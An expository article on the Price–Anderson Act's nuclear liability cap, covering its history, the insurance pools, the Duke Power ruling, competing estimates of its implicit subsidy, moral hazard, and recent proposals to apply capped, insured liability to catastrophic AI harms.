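# The Price–Anderson liability cap as a hidden subsidy, and its use as a warning about AI safe harbors

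## The 1957 liability cap and the dispute over whether reactors could be insured

The Price–Anderson Act, a 1957 United States law, limits what the nuclear power industry must pay for the harm from any one reactor accident. Critics say this cap subsidizes nuclear power outside any budget, because the public bears the rest of a catastrophic loss. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2002), counted the Act among the industry's implicit subsidies, which the state gives by taking on a cost or risk instead of paying out money. Defenders answer that the Act has cost taxpayers very little and that accident victims would fare worse without it. Since 2024, people debating how far the law should protect AI developers have also cited the dispute as a precedent or a warning.

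An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a reactor accident contaminates a farm, the farmer bears a cost that the price of electricity didn't include. Liability law shifts that cost back to the company, which then has a reason to include it in its prices and to spend money on avoiding it. Under ordinary negligence law, the farmer has to prove that the company was careless, while under strict liability the company pays either way. Under both rules, a company can pay no more than it owns. A firm with $1 billion in assets that does $10 billion of damage goes bankrupt and leaves $9 billion unpaid. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Because bankruptcy limits liability in practice, some losses could have gone unpaid even without the Price–Anderson cap.

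### Why Congress acted

During the Second World War, the federal government promised to pay accident claims against its nuclear contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies, which again raised the question of who would pay. According to McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, an insurance history from the late 1960s, reactor owners asked insurers for liability cover of $10 million, $25 million, $50 million or more. No single insurer could write policies that large, even with heavy reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves), so American insurers formed pools in 1956. One pool of 138 companies put up $46.5 million for liability claims and another of 105 companies put up $13.5 million, for a total of $60 million per reactor owner. About a third of the pools' money came from reinsurers abroad.

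McClure thought these sums showed the courage of the people who raised them, but the sums were still small compared with the possible harm. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an accident study, WASH-740, that put the worst-case damage in the billions of dollars. Utilities and reactor makers would not build reactors while the possible damage so far exceeded the available coverage.

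Congress had two aims in passing the Price-Anderson Act, according to the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), which a Washington law office wrote for the industry. It wanted to guarantee money for victims and to cap private liability so that companies would enter the business. Legislators reasoned that without a cap, a company would go bankrupt after a very large accident and leave the injured with nothing. Under the Act, the reactor owner bought $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more, almost nine-tenths of the total. All liability stopped at $560 million.

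The arrangement was set to last ten years. Bradley (2024), a critic who writes for a free-market energy blog, describes that period in *A Permanent Subsidy?* as a window for the industry to prove that it was economical and safe. Congress instead extended the Act in 1966, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The 2024 extension, part of that year's appropriations law, runs for forty years, to the end of 2065. Each expiry date has mattered only for new reactors, because reactors already covered keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

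The extensions also changed who pays. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which every reactor owner owes, up to a fixed amount, after a large accident at any reactor. By 1978, according to a U.S. Supreme Court case described below, the $560 million consisted of $315 million from the owners of 63 reactors, $140 million from private insurers and $105 million from the federal government. The total had not changed in twenty years, but the government's share had fallen by almost four-fifths, and it kept falling as more reactors opened. The 1988 amendments raised the limit for a power plant from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion, nearly all of it in retrospective premiums.

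### Who pays today

The table follows the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurance pool, for the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million for each reactor | about $15.0 billion |
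| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more for each reactor | about $0.75 billion |
| Damage above the cap (about $16.3 billion) | Nobody, unless Congress acts | no fixed amount |

The count of 95 covers 94 operating reactors and one closed unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the primary cover. It charged an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

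Reactor owners would raise the $15 billion only after an accident. The law limits what they pay to $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The legal scholars Reitze and Rowe (1987), who examined an earlier and much smaller version of the scheme, objected that deferring the premiums created only an "illusion of coverage". They wanted the utilities to build up a self-insured fund in advance.

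Something close to the 1957 design still applies to small reactors. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts owes no retrospective premiums. The owner buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for any further damage up to a limit of $560 million, the same figure as in 1957. Several of the reactors that companies now plan are below 100 megawatts. The law makes a different concession for larger modular units by counting a plant with several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each, up to 1,300 megawatts together, as one reactor when retrospective premiums come due.

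The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan released radioactive material from three reactors, and media reports put the damage to the public above $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would owe a separate round of retrospective premiums for each of the three reactors.

### What victims get, and two early tests

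In exchange for the cap, the Act makes it easier for victims to claim. The reactor's owner is liable for all damage to the public, even if a supplier or contractor caused it. After a severe release, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must give up most of its legal defenses. Victims then have to prove harm and its cause but not carelessness, a standard close to strict liability. One federal court hears all the claims. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, says this speeds up payment. Victims cannot rely on their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

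Since 1975 the Act has also included a promise that Congress will review any accident whose damage exceeds the cap and take whatever action it thinks necessary to protect the public. No amount or source of money is specified, so Congress could use taxpayers' money, collect more from the industry, or do little.

The courts considered whether this was a fair trade in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Forty people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued, together with an environmental group and a labor union. On March 31, 1977, the federal judge James B. McMillan struck the cap down. *Accidents and Bookies* (1977), in the Environmental Law Reporter, predicted that the decision would elate opponents of nuclear power. McMillan found that the amount victims could recover had no rational relation to their potential losses, that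 the cap tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety, and that victims got nothing adequate in return. He also held that it denied them equal protection, since a few people near the plants bore the injury while society as a whole got the benefit. To let the plaintiffs sue, he had first found that Duke could not complete and run its plants "but for" the Act, which gave critics a very plain statement that the industry depended on the cap.

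The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in June 1978. It treated the cap as economic regulation, which American courts uphold if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and it accepted encouraging private nuclear power as such a purpose. The justices reasoned that any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary, but that Congress had chosen this one believing a larger accident was extremely unlikely, and had promised to step in if one happened. They doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims anything in exchange for limiting their right to damages. If it did, they considered an assured fund and the waiver of defenses a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit against a utility that might go bankrupt. On safety, they pointed to federal licensing and to the losses a utility would itself suffer in an accident. They did not try to measure how strongly the cap affects safety.

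Nine months later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers had $140 million available under the primary layer. According to the NRC, when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, adjusters advanced them money for living expenses. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Altogether the insurers paid about $71 million, including litigation costs.

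Supporters can fairly cite this as a case of quick payment, but it did not test the cap. The accident released little radioactivity, and the claims came to about half of the primary layer. No American accident has ever drawn on the retrospective premiums.

### Was the insurers' refusal a verdict on the danger?

Because insurers specialize in judging risk, critics have read the $60 million limit of 1957 as a sign that insurers thought reactors were too dangerous to cover. Bradley argues that if reactors are as safe as the industry maintains, private insurers should be willing to take over, and that if the industry still needs a liability cap after almost seventy years, reactors cannot be so safe. One of his readers replied that the industry needs the Act because of public hysteria and greedy tort lawyers. Bradley answered that a safe technology would not need a cap on lawsuits.

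The nuclear industry still regards the cap as a precondition for building reactors in the United States. Fear of liability also holds up foreign financing. In July 2026, a $40 billion plan for Japanese financing of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because the Japanese side feared its lenders might have to pay for an American meltdown, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had given assurances, but not in writing.

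The defenders' better reply is that an insurer's willingness to sell depends on much besides the chance of an accident. Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose an insurer has *n* similar and independent policies, each with a yearly chance *p* of a loss of fixed size. It expects *np* losses a year, and the typical swing around that number is roughly 1/√(*np*) of it. With a million drivers who each have a one-in-twenty chance of a crash, the insurer expects 50,000 crashes a year, and the swing is under half a percent. With 95 reactors that each have a one-in-400 chance of a serious accident, it expects about a quarter of an accident a year, and the swing is about twice the expected loss. Most years bring no large claim, but a single accident takes the full $500 million, roughly six years of premiums from all the country's sites combined.

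The losses are also correlated. One accident can wreck the reactor, damage the houses around it and harm many people's health at once, and the same companies could have to pay all of those claims. According to McClure, insurers excluded nuclear damage from ordinary policies because they had committed as much as they could to the pools and could not risk paying again through homeowners' or boiler policies. In 1957 they also had almost no loss records from which to set a price.

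Insurers have responded to other risks of this kind in the same way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they excluded terrorism from their policies or raised premiums sharply, as Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurers as private regulators. Those decisions had little to do with the risk to any particular building. Trout favors a larger role for insurers in high-risk industries, including AI, whose insurability is now also disputed. But he concedes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that pooling does not work very well for rare and severe losses.

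Still, insurance capacity, the largest loss that insurers together are willing and able to cover, explains the cap better in 1957 than in the decades since. By 1980, large American insurers could have covered more than they did. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) calculates that a total loss that year would have cost the insurance pool $460 million for property and liability together, with foreign reinsurers paying half. The remaining $230 million was about 4 percent of one year's profits for the large American insurers in its sample, and much less than 1 percent of their net worth. Many of these companies barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their 1979 annual reports.

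Trout finds that the pool's maximum cover has not grown substantially in real terms since 1957, although its members now keep more of the risk and pass less to reinsurers, a sign of growing confidence. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, an insurance executive's guide for developers, still describes the market as "capacity constrained". Insurers have sold the first layer of cover at a profit for almost seventy years, so they probably never thought reactors uninsurable as such. They decline to cover losses so large that one accident could ruin them, and would do so even if they thought the accident very unlikely.

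### What the premiums implied about accidents

Because insurers did sell the first layer, their prices hold some information about how often they expected to pay. Chernick and colleagues, consultants working for the NRC, tried to extract it. They modeled the premium with an equation that rearranges to

*P* × *A* = *R* × *F* × (1 − *N*) / *S*

where *P* is the yearly chance of a major accident at one reactor, *R* the yearly premium, *N* the share of the premium that goes to expenses, *F* the share of all losses that comes from major accidents, and *S* the insurers' payment for one such accident. *A* corrects for investment income, refunds and similar features of the policies. For liability insurance in 1981 the average premium was $380,000 and expenses took 30 percent. *F* was 99 percent, since all reactor incidents other than Three Mile Island had together cost the liability pool less than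 $350,000. With *S* between $73 million and $93 million, the right-hand side comes to between one in 353 and one in 277. The same sum for property insurance gives one in 571 to one in 327. After estimating *A*, the consultants concluded that the insurers' rates implied about one major accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

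The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called the Rasmussen Report, gave a rate fifty times lower, at one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The two figures measure slightly different things. The government's study counted core meltdowns, on the view that only a meltdown could cause a large release. Chernick and colleagues wanted the rate of accidents that close a reactor for good and leave it more contaminated than normal operation would, and they judged the events behind the insurers' premiums to be roughly comparable. That category includes some accidents without a meltdown, so a higher rate is to be expected, though hardly one fifty times higher.

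Trout describes both figures as rates of core damage and reports that a 1992 NRC study, based on actual events, found the insurers' number more accurate. The American record up to early 1981 also suggests this. By then, light-water reactors, the standard American type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate had been one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would have been under 3 percent.

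But the insurers' apparent foresight is partly due to timing. The premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident, when the observed rate of one in 517 could already be calculated. A fairer test is an estimate from 1973, when Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, inferred a rate of one in 1,700 from the premiums of the day for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant itself. Chernick and colleagues rejected his method, which relied on the price of the last million dollars of cover. Even so, his rate was more than ten times the one the government published two years later. Premiums also reflect uncertainty as well as expected losses. An insurer that expects few accidents but distrusts its own estimate will charge extra, and an outsider cannot tell it from an insurer that expects many. The consultants found no strong reason to think the pools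 charged much for this uncertainty, but they could not rule it out.

Serious reactor accidents have been rarer than the 1981 premiums implied. Devanney's *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap* puts the world's total operating experience at about 22,500 reactor-years. Five large power reactors have melted down in that time, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or one per 4,500 reactor-years. That is over four times the government's rate and about a tenth of the insurers'. Counting smaller and older reactors that suffered fuel damage would bring the rate closer to the insurers' figure. But one in 400 is surely too high for the present American fleet, because it would mean a serious accident about every four years, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. The premiums also provide no estimate of the damage beyond the policy limit,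 because insurers never sold cover for it.

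## Is the cap a subsidy, and how large? Estimates since 1975

Reactor owners don't have to insure against damage above the cap. In Regulation, Anthony Heyes argues that this saving is a subsidy even if no accident ever happens. He writes that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Likewise, the nuclear industry gains every quarter it doesn't have to buy full cover. The argument requires only that some possible accident would cost more than the cap, which Heyes notes nobody disputes.

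### The case against calling it a subsidy

In a 1992 letter to the same magazine, the economist Benjamin Zycher denied that the Act subsidizes anyone. By Heyes's account, Zycher distinguished an expected subsidy from an actual one, which would arise only if an accident led to payments beyond the limit, and no accident ever had. Heyes called this fuzzy thinking, because protection against a loss is worth something before the loss occurs.

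Zycher made a different argument in *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (2016), an article for The Hill. He drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that the aim should be to minimize the damage from accidents plus the cost of avoiding it, whoever does the avoiding. If everyone near a planned reactor could move away at no cost, the ideal liability would be zero, because they would leave and an accident would hurt nobody. Moving does cost something, but Zycher thought the point still held in part. If owners had to compensate their neighbors in full, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors, much as disaster grants encourage building in hurricane zones. A cap leaves part of the risk with the neighbors, which keeps some of them away. He conceded that owners should still bear substantial liability, because cooling systems and containment buildings are plainly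 the cheapest protection against much of the damage, and that a cap would serve no purpose if politicians were going to compensate the victims anyway.

This is an argument that the cap is efficient, but an efficient cap can still be a subsidy. If the neighbors carry a risk so that the owner can save a premium, the owner has received something of value. The efficiency argument is also weak in practice. In the hurricane case, Zycher relied on fairly priced insurance to show builders what a risky location costs. People near a reactor see no such price, because their policies exclude nuclear accidents. Congress has also promised to review any accident that exceeds the cap, so his own caveat about politicians applies.

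Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee in January 2002 that Price-Anderson was not a federal subsidy because "the cost of Price-Anderson coverage is included in the cost of electricity." Heyes agreed that customers pay for the coverage that plant owners buy, but answered that the subsidy lies in the coverage owners don't buy.

Government agencies have mostly agreed with Heyes on this point. The NRC concluded in a 1983 report to Congress that "the subsidy is real", according to *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, a fact sheet from the Safe Energy Communication Council, a coalition of groups critical of nuclear power. The NRC did not estimate the subsidy's size. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had reached the same view in *Analysis of the Price-Anderson Act* (1980), but they recommended keeping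 the Act. They thought that commercial nuclear power would not have progressed as far without it and that it had compensated victims reasonably well.

Critics also point to the industry's lobbying. In *Nuclear Power*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Koplow (2011) asks why the industry has fought for more than half a century to keep the subsidy if it is tiny. In *Price-Anderson*, on his Earth Track website, he suggests ending the cap, since by the industry's account owners could then expand their coverage at almost no cost. The free-market institute AIER (2026) also supports repeal, so that private parties take over both insurance and safety regulation.

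A company can value a cap highly even if the average saving is small, because the cap removes the risk of a loss that would bankrupt the company. It is also unclear whether reactor owners could buy the extra insurance they would need without the cap. The insurance pools told the GAO in 1980 that even much higher premiums would not attract more cover. Koplow suspects that much of the cap's value comes from cheaper borrowing, because lenders would charge more if a single accident could bankrupt the borrower. None of the following estimates includes that benefit.

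### Estimates from insurance premiums

The GAO made the first estimate in 1975. It used the premiums of the day to estimate how much more owners would have paid for insurance without the limit, assuming that insurers would refund two-thirds of the money after ten years without an accident. The estimate was $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year in 2001 dollars, depending on how many reactors shared a site. In *Nuclear Power Costs and Subsidies* (1979), the GAO warned that applying these figures to every reactor left out the protection the Act also gave suppliers, engineers and fuel makers.

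Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the cost of large accidents from the price of insuring small ones. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic curve, which allows for many small accidents and a few enormous ones. If *q* is the damage in millions of dollars, the yearly chance that a reactor has an accident at least that bad is

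*S*(*q*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^*a* × *q*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are unknown. Two facts are enough to find them. The premium for the first $160 million of cover, after the insurer's expenses, should equal what the insurer expects to pay out. And the curve should match the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The curve then gives the expected excess loss, the yearly chance of an accident times the average damage above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982 and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

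They had misread the insurance contract as covering only accidents with total damage of up to $160 million, when the insurers in fact pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Part of the premium therefore covers catastrophes, so the same premium implies fewer accidents than they thought. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), a comment on the article, found that the mistake had inflated the estimated subsidy by a factor of between four and ten. Their later paper, *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), gave corrected figures of about $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after.

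By then, others had used the original numbers. In 1992 the Department of Energy used them to value the subsidy to the whole industry at $3.05 billion a year, and a few years later an expert witness cited them in a Canadian court.

The corrected figures also have a problem. They rest on an NRC estimate of eight chances in ten million per year of an accident costing $10 billion or more. A $10 billion accident with that probability costs $8,000 a year on average, but the estimated subsidy is almost 300 times as large, so most of it must come from the assumed shape of the curve. An expected loss should respond about as strongly to a tenfold rise in damage as to a tenfold rise in probability. But when Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the method to a reactor in Ontario, raising the worst-case damage from C$10 billion to C$100 billion increased the subsidy about elevenfold. Raising the probability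 of a C$10 billion accident tenfold increased it by only 11 percent, from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million a year.

In 2002 Heyes rejected the method he had used himself. He wrote that inferring the odds of a catastrophe from prices makes sense if somebody knows those odds, but that no one inside the insurance companies does, a situation he called "symmetric ignorance". He and Liston-Heyes thought the true subsidy might well be ten times their own estimate, and they did not believe their estimate was more accurate than Dubin and Rothwell's. The insurers had already told the GAO in 1980 that the amount of cover depended on how much each company was willing to risk, and that they had no actuarial basis for judging the safety of nuclear power.

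### Estimates from accident studies

In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy from the probability and damage of accidents rather than from insurance premiums. It took the probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia and the damage from a government model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia, counting $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. It concluded that an accident costing about $500 billion would happen three times in 100 million years, and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even if the true subsidy were ten times higher, the cost of electricity would rise by only about 1 percent.

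Those numbers do not produce the published figure. Three accidents of $500 billion each in 100 million years average $15,000 a year, one-fortieth of it. The Congressional Budget Office may have added up the losses over a plant's forty-year life, but it does not explain the step. Koplow complained that outsiders could not judge whether the office's assumptions made sense. The office cautioned against treating the result as precise.

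Faure and Fiore (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, report a subsidy of similar size in France, between €0.14 million and €3.3 million per reactor-year under the country's €91 million cap. The calculation combines the chance of a core meltdown with a 19 percent chance that a meltdown leads to a major release. It leaves out accidents due to human error, natural disaster or attack, on the ground that nobody can assign them a probability. This omission is serious, because operator error contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island and an earthquake and tsunami caused the one at Fukushima.

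After Fukushima, Koplow divided an early damage estimate of $246 billion by all the nuclear electricity Japan generated from 1980 to 2009 and got 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. This method assigns the whole loss to the country that had the accident, so it would give a subsidy of zero for the United States.

The table puts the estimates on a common scale. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a subsidy of one cent per kilowatt-hour equals about $79 million a year. The amounts are in dollars of different years, but this matters little because the estimates are so far apart.

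| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra premiums (1975) | $0.32–0.40 million | 0.004–0.005¢ |
| Fitted curve (1990), before 1982 | $60 million | 0.76¢ |
| Fitted curve (1990), after 1988 | $22 million | 0.28¢ |
| Corrected curve (1998), before 1988 | $13.3 million | 0.17¢ |
| Corrected curve (1998), after 1988 | $2.3 million | 0.03¢ |
| US accident studies (2008) | $0.6 million | 0.008¢ |
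| French accident studies (2009) | €0.14–3.3 million | 0.002–0.04 euro cents |

Heyes gave a much larger figure in his article, writing that his work with Liston-Heyes suggested a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would be $158 million to $237 million per reactor per year. Their American estimate after 1988 was $2.3 million, or 0.03 cents, so the figure in the article looks too high by a factor of 70 to 100. Its most likely source is their Canadian study, in which a C$100 billion worst case gave a subsidy of 2.8 to 3.6 Canadian cents. All the smaller worst cases in that study gave 1.2 cents or less.

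Heyes also offered a personal guess of half a cent to 30 cents. At 30 cents, the expected losses of the 103 reactors then covered would come to more than $240 billion a year, or more than two $100 billion accidents. Koplow chose a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents and cited Heyes for 0.5 to 2.5, but Heyes's article gives 30 cents as the upper end. The high figures that campaigners quote therefore have little support, while the low ones depend on official accident probabilities, which have been too optimistic before.

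### An illustrative calculation

The estimated size of the subsidy depends heavily on the assumed probability of an accident. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage and the Act's layers of insurance and industry payments cover $16 billion, leaving $84 billion unpaid. If such accidents happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected unpaid loss is $840,000 a year per reactor, or about 0.01 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, it is $84 million a year per reactor, or about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

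The worldwide accident rate falls between these rates. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have caused very large off-site damage in about 22,500 reactor-years, or roughly one per 11,000 reactor-years. At that rate the expected excess loss is about $7.5 million a year, or 0.1 cents. The true American figure could be lower, because Chernobyl's design was unlike that of American reactors. It could also be higher, because the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima has reached about $198 billion. Two accidents are also too few to estimate the rate reliably. An insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because it would have to hold capital against a claim that might never come.

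The comparisons above assume that an owner without the cap would be fully insured, but it might not be. An owner with $20 billion of assets and no cap could pay at most $20 billion of the $100 billion, leaving $80 billion unpaid. Victims would recover only $4 billion more than under the Act, and less if the accident also destroyed much of the owner's assets. The owner would lose everything without the cap, but with it would owe at most about $166 million per reactor after the accident, while its insurers and the owners of other reactors would pay nearly all the rest of the compensation. The cap therefore affects who pays, and the owner's incentives, far more than it affects what victims receive.

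*Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002), by Geoffrey Rothwell, co-author of the 1990 estimate, centers on bankruptcy. According to a summary by Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, Rothwell argued that many reactor owners were worth less than the Price–Anderson limit, so victims could collect more under the Act than under ordinary law. He concluded that the industry had received "no direct subsidy". This doesn't rule out an indirect one, since an owner can gain from the cap without receiving public money.

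Bankruptcy also shrinks the measured subsidy. In the example, an uncapped owner could lose no more than $20 billion, so at one accident in 100,000 reactor-years the cap saves it at most $200,000 a year rather than $840,000. The saving is smaller still for a company that owns a single plant and little else. Koplow cites a 2004 federal audit that found such companies owned nearly 30 percent of American reactors. Because the industry's payments would arrive over several years, he also discounted them at 12 percent a year, reducing the nominal $12.7 billion of cover to about $8.5 billion. On that basis, a solvent owner without a cap might pay victims considerably more than they would receive under the Act.

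### Does the cap make reactors less safe?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. In theory, the cap gives a reactor's owner less reason to spend money on preventing an accident. It also gives the owner less financial reason to stop an accident from getting worse once the damage has passed the cap, because further harm to the public adds nothing to the owner's liability. By limiting liability, the cap may also lead companies to build more reactors than they otherwise would. A vice president of New Brunswick Power, a Canadian utility, said in 1994 that his company would not have built its Point Lepreau plant without Canada's cap.

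A serious accident can still destroy an owner's plant, worth billions of dollars, and leave the company buying replacement power for years. Koplow found that Constellation Energy, which planned a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, carried about $6.5 billion of insurance for its own property and lost output. That was 14 times the coverage for harm to outsiders that the Act would require from the new reactor itself. A company with that much at stake has strong reasons to prevent a meltdown, whatever its liability. But once the core has melted, the plant is already lost, and measures that keep radioactive material away from the neighbors save the owner little, so the cap could matter more for those measures.

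Regulation is meant to make up for the weak safety incentives under the cap. If the NRC dictated every safety decision, those incentives would do no harm, because the owner could not skimp on safety. Heyes doubts that any regulator can do this without in effect running the plant.

A Canadian trial in the mid-1990s examined the question. The City of Toronto and others challenged the country's Nuclear Liability Act, which capped an operator's liability at C$75 million, and eventually lost. Ralph Winter, a University of Toronto economist and co-author of *The economics of nuclear accident law* (1997), testified as an expert witness. He said an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it weighed the cost of extra safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. That supports the argument that a cap weakens the incentive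 to spend on safety, though any well-run company would compare costs with or without a cap. In August 1997 Ontario Hydro shut down seven of its 19 reactors after a report criticized management and training and rated safety as only "minimally acceptable". Regulation had evidently left room for poor practice, but nothing in that episode links the poor practice to the cap.

Nobody has measured how much the cap affects accident risk. Severe accidents are too rare to compare accident rates with and without the cap, and American power reactors have operated under the Act since 1957, so there is no earlier period without one. Under cross-examination, Winter said he was confident that accidents were more likely when operators were liable for only a few cents of each dollar of damage. He could not say whether the risk was 13 percent or 35 percent higher, and he did not believe anyone could.

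## Proposals since 2024 for capped and insured AI liability

Since 2024 several writers have proposed a version of the Price–Anderson Act for AI. The most direct proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), would make developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not the businesses that used its model. Liability would also be capped, and every developer would have to buy insurance.

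Trout argues that without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive. Exclusive liability lets insurers commit more money to one policy, because they don't have to hold some back for claims against other companies over the same accident. Compulsory insurance would also give developers a definite yearly cost now in place of an uncertain one later, which matters because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

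Trout answers the objection that a cap invites moral hazard by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the law sets the cap "well above" what the developer could pay and requires insurance, victims receive more than they would under ordinary law. He adds that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful.

This works for a small company. A developer with $5 billion of assets and $20 billion of compulsory cover could pay victims at least $20 billion instead of $5 billion. Trout examined the largest companies' finances in 2025 and found that it works much less well for them. He assumed that insurers would sell one company at most about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay that much themselves, while many startups could not.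 He wrote that this surprised him because his earlier work had treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem.

Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion. He doubted OpenAI had $20 billion in cash, but thought both might be able to raise the money if the bill did not scare investors away.

For the largest companies, no cap can be both insurable and harmless to victims. A cap well above what Alphabet could pay would be many hundreds of billions of dollars, and all American property and casualty insurers hold only about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital against every risk they cover. Insurers could cover liability up to a $20 billion cap, but that cap would excuse a rich company from damages it could afford. If a company with $200 billion did $300 billion of damage, the cap would cost victims up to $180 billion.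 The Price–Anderson cap costs victims less than that because many reactor owners would have gone bankrupt anyway.

In a 2025 article, Trout recommends a narrower rule that would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries. A liability cap would be optional. After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so he wants the government to encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the companies failed to form one, the government would force insurers into a joint pool.

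### The insurance market in 2026

Even $500 million is more cover than insurers are known to have sold. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI has cover of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Specialist policies for businesses that use AI cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

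General insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude it from their ordinary business policies, and by April 2026 the regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, wants to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff merely mentioned AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own.

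CSIS explains the retreat with a nine-part test of insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied it to generative AI in 2025 and found that AI failed three parts and struggled with five. The two failures that are harder to dismiss are the maximum possible loss, since a defect in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, and information, because insurers can't see how their customers use AI. CSIS identifies the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. To show that AI has no stable average loss, it lists a C$812 loss over an Air Canada chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud and Anthropic's copyright settlement. But an insurer would price a chatbot's mistake, a fraud and a copyright claim separately, so the differences in size are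 weak evidence.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", as quoted by CSIS. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Several insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, without government help. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about everyday losses, though the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. But a market in $50 million policies is weak evidence that anyone would insure a $50 billion catastrophe.

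### Layered designs with a federal backstop

For catastrophes, CSIS recommends a federal backstop. Private insurance would pay first, then the AI industry through assessments after the event, much like the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums. The government would cover any remaining losses.

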